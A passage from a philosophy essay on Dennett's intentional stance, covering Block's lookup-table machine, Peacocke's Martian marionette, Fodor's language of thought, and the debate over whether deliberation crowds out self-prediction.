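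Dennett had argued that predictability "puts a severe constraint on the internal constitution of a genuine believer". A brain has billions of cells, which is far too few to store a reply to everything, so it must have some efficient way of working replies out. If so, we can infer from how a real thing behaves that it isn't a list of answers. This is a good reply for actual things, but a weaker defence of Dennett's statement that being predictable in this way is all there is to being a believer, since that statement seems to cover conceivable things as well. *Behaviorism and psychologism* defends the emphasis on behaviour differently, by arguing that Block's machine is disqualified by its use of language and not by its inner processes.

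Block also describes a machine that needs no list. It calculates the path of every particle in your body and makes a robot do whatever you would do, much as one of Nozick's Martians might. Block thinks this machine would not be intelligent either, because when you would be doing philosophy, it would be calculating paths. This is less convincing than his verdict on the list machine, because the calculation would have to follow everything that happens in your brain as you think.

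The philosopher Christopher Peacocke imagined a human body without a brain, controlled by a computer on Mars. Byrne explains in *Interpretivism* that the computer holds a vast but finite list of what a typical human would do, given any past history and present stimulation. Peacocke concluded that the body was "just a Martian marionette" with no beliefs or desires. Byrne finds this debatable and thinks the distance to Mars is misleading. He says that shrinking the computer to the size of a brain and putting it in the body's head should not change our opinion of the body's mind. The computer would still work from a list, as Block's machine does.

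Byrne adds that a philosopher who ties belief to interpretation can let the interpreter know about such inner facts. But Dennett's definition mentions only predictability. Stich quotes him as conceding that we would have to revise our view of some "people" if we discovered that Martians were controlling them as puppets. Stich points out that this discovery shouldn't matter if being predictable is enough.

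A pure instrumentalist can predict both the machine and the puppet from the beliefs they seem to have, and never claimed that those beliefs were real. The examples therefore count only against Dennett's version of instrumentalism. But some predictions still depend on what is inside. Suppose someone erases from Block's list every conversation that begins with a particular series of twenty sentences. The machine would be unable to answer a question after that opening, but could still answer the same question in a conversation that began differently. An injury to Aunt Bertha's brain would be very unlikely to have that effect.

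### Whether beliefs must be causes inside us

Fodor's language-of-thought theory, which *Propositional Attitudes and the Language of Thought* (1985) examines, requires beliefs to be inner causes of behaviour, so the right kind of behaviour, or even the right kind of insides, is not enough. Dennett says that Fodor explains the success of everyday psychology as one would explain the pictures of bars, by positing a perfect pattern inside that accidents such as slips and misperceptions partly hide.

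Dennett uses a second set of pictures to show another way a pattern can arise. He began with black dots clustered around five evenly spaced lines, thinning out gradually on either side. A program then repeatedly picked three dots at random, one above another, and gave all three the colour of the majority. After many rounds the picture had bars with fairly sharp edges, although no step had drawn a bar. Similarly, speech may give our beliefs their sharp edges, as with the customer who had to say how many baked beans he wanted.

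Dennett argues that beliefs still cause behaviour on this view, though Fodor could object that they don't. His example is a restaurant sign that says "Free Lunch". It will draw a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo, because more people there will read it and come to believe that lunch is free. Changing what the sign means to passers-by will affect the crowd more than changing its colour. If we can reliably change what people do by changing what they believe, then by the usual standards of experiment their beliefs are causes.

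Knowing that someone has a belief does not show what that belief is like inside their head. In Dennett's example, a Frenchman named Jacques shoots a man in Trafalgar Square. Sherlock arrests him, Tom reads about it in *The Times* and Boris reads about it in *Pravda*. All four believe that a Frenchman has committed a murder there, but Dennett doubts that people with such different experiences share any single inner state. Stich answers that their states need only be similar enough for whatever we want to say about them, so they could still be inner causes.

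Dennett expects some loose version of Fodor's inner language to prove correct. A finite brain copes with an almost unlimited variety of sentences and situations, and human language is our only model of a system that can do this. But he notes that every detailed proposal so far becomes unmanageably complex, and he objects to treating the theory as obvious. His objection seems right, since people predicted one another successfully long before anyone proposed the theory.

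Fodor's demand is a more serious problem for pure instrumentalism than for Dennett's view. If beliefs were merely convenient fictions, it would be strange that changing them changed what people do. An instrumentalist may decline to explain this, but will then have little idea when predictions based on beliefs are likely to fail. Dennett can say that beliefs are causes, though he has also called them "idealized fictions". Lynne Rudder Baker argues in *Instrumental Intentionality* (1989) that such conflicts between his official theory and how he treats its key concepts cannot be resolved.

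### Deciding what to have for dinner

So far we have been predicting other people. Suppose instead that you are about to order in a restaurant. A friend who knows your habits thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that you will have the fish. You may agree, but you still have to order. The reason to have the fish would be that you would like it better than the soup, not that you are likely to order it.

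Evidence also works differently for you than for your friend. Your friend's certainty that you will have the soup won't make you order it. But if you are certain because you have settled on the soup, you will order it, and if you had settled on the fish, you would have been right about that instead. So you can't choose just by predicting what you will order, because the evidence that would settle the question doesn't exist until you decide.

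In *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, Isaac Levi maintains that you can't coherently predict what you will do while you are deciding, or even assign probabilities to your options. Rabinowicz (2002), in *Does practical deliberation crowd out self-prediction?*, examines an argument for this that depends on betting. The odds at which someone will bet on an event normally show how probable they think it is. But suppose you would pay 50 cents extra to have the soup instead of the fish, and someone offers you $10 if you order the fish, for a stake of $9. You should accept and order the fish, because the dollar you gain is more than the 50 cents the soup is worth to you. If the offer is $1 for a stake of 90 cents, the odds are the same but you gain only 10 cents, so you should refuse. Your answer depends on the size of the gain and not on the odds, so it doesn't reveal how probable you think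 it is that you will order the fish.

Alan Hájek, in *Deliberation welcomes prediction* (2016), rejects the main arguments for Levi's view and holds that you can rationally have probabilities for what you will choose while you deliberate. One can reply that the betting argument shows only that bets are a bad way to measure these probabilities, because the bet changes what you will do. Levi's claim is about the choice you are making now, so it is compatible with predicting your later choices, which is certainly useful. If you know that you will finish a box of chocolates once you have opened it, you may decide not to buy it.

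Katia Vavova agrees that Hájek defeats many bad arguments, but says in *Deliberation and Prediction* (2016) that he overlooks the best argument and a puzzle we all face as agents. Liu and Price, in *Heart of DARCness*, think the view has a valid core and some of the dispute is only about terminology. The restaurant example supports at least a modest version of the view, in which you may think you're 90 per cent likely to have the fish but can't use that figure to decide whether to have it.

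A Martian who knew what you were going to order at a restaurant might not be able to tell you without changing your order. If you were determined to prove it wrong, you would order the soup when it said "fish" and the fish when it said "soup", so neither prediction could come true. If you were happy to follow its advice, either prediction would come true. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) considers the stronger claim that free choices are sometimes unpredictable even to someone with full information about the agent, and even when the agent doesn't decide at random. The stubborn diner does not establish that claim, because the Martian could still write down the right answer and keep it hidden until you had ordered.

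Dennett argues that even the Martians would need to take the intentional stance towards themselves, although they could also treat themselves and one another as physical objects. To make a forecast, a Martian has to consider which calculations to trust and what the evidence supports, and in doing so it treats itself as having beliefs that ought to fit the evidence. If it calculated that its own hand was about to write "the car will arrive at 6.40", it would still have to decide whether the car would arrive then. It would also need to take the intentional stance towards any other being it wanted to learn from.

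Choice may be more than a tool of prediction. If we all had the Martians' powers, we could predict strangers without asking what they want, but we would still have to decide what to have for dinner, because better forecasts could not decide for us. And while you are choosing between the soup and the fish, you can hardly regard your reasons as a fiction that helps other people predict what you will do.

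The opposite conclusion is that although we cannot avoid thinking of ourselves as choosing, this tells us nothing further about the world. Similarly, you need to know where you are on a city map to use it, but marking your position doesn't add a street. Dennett (1988), reviewing a book by Fodor, argued similarly that our inability to manage without talk of beliefs does not establish Fodor's kind of realism about them.

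A diner deciding between the soup and the fish is a counterexample to the claim that talk of choosing serves only to predict, because the diner isn't forecasting anything. An instrumentalist can allow for this by saying that such talk is also a tool for making decisions, and that we should judge it partly by how well those decisions turn out. A forecast couldn't settle whether the diner really chooses in some further sense, because two Martians who disagreed about that would still expect the diner to order the same dish.
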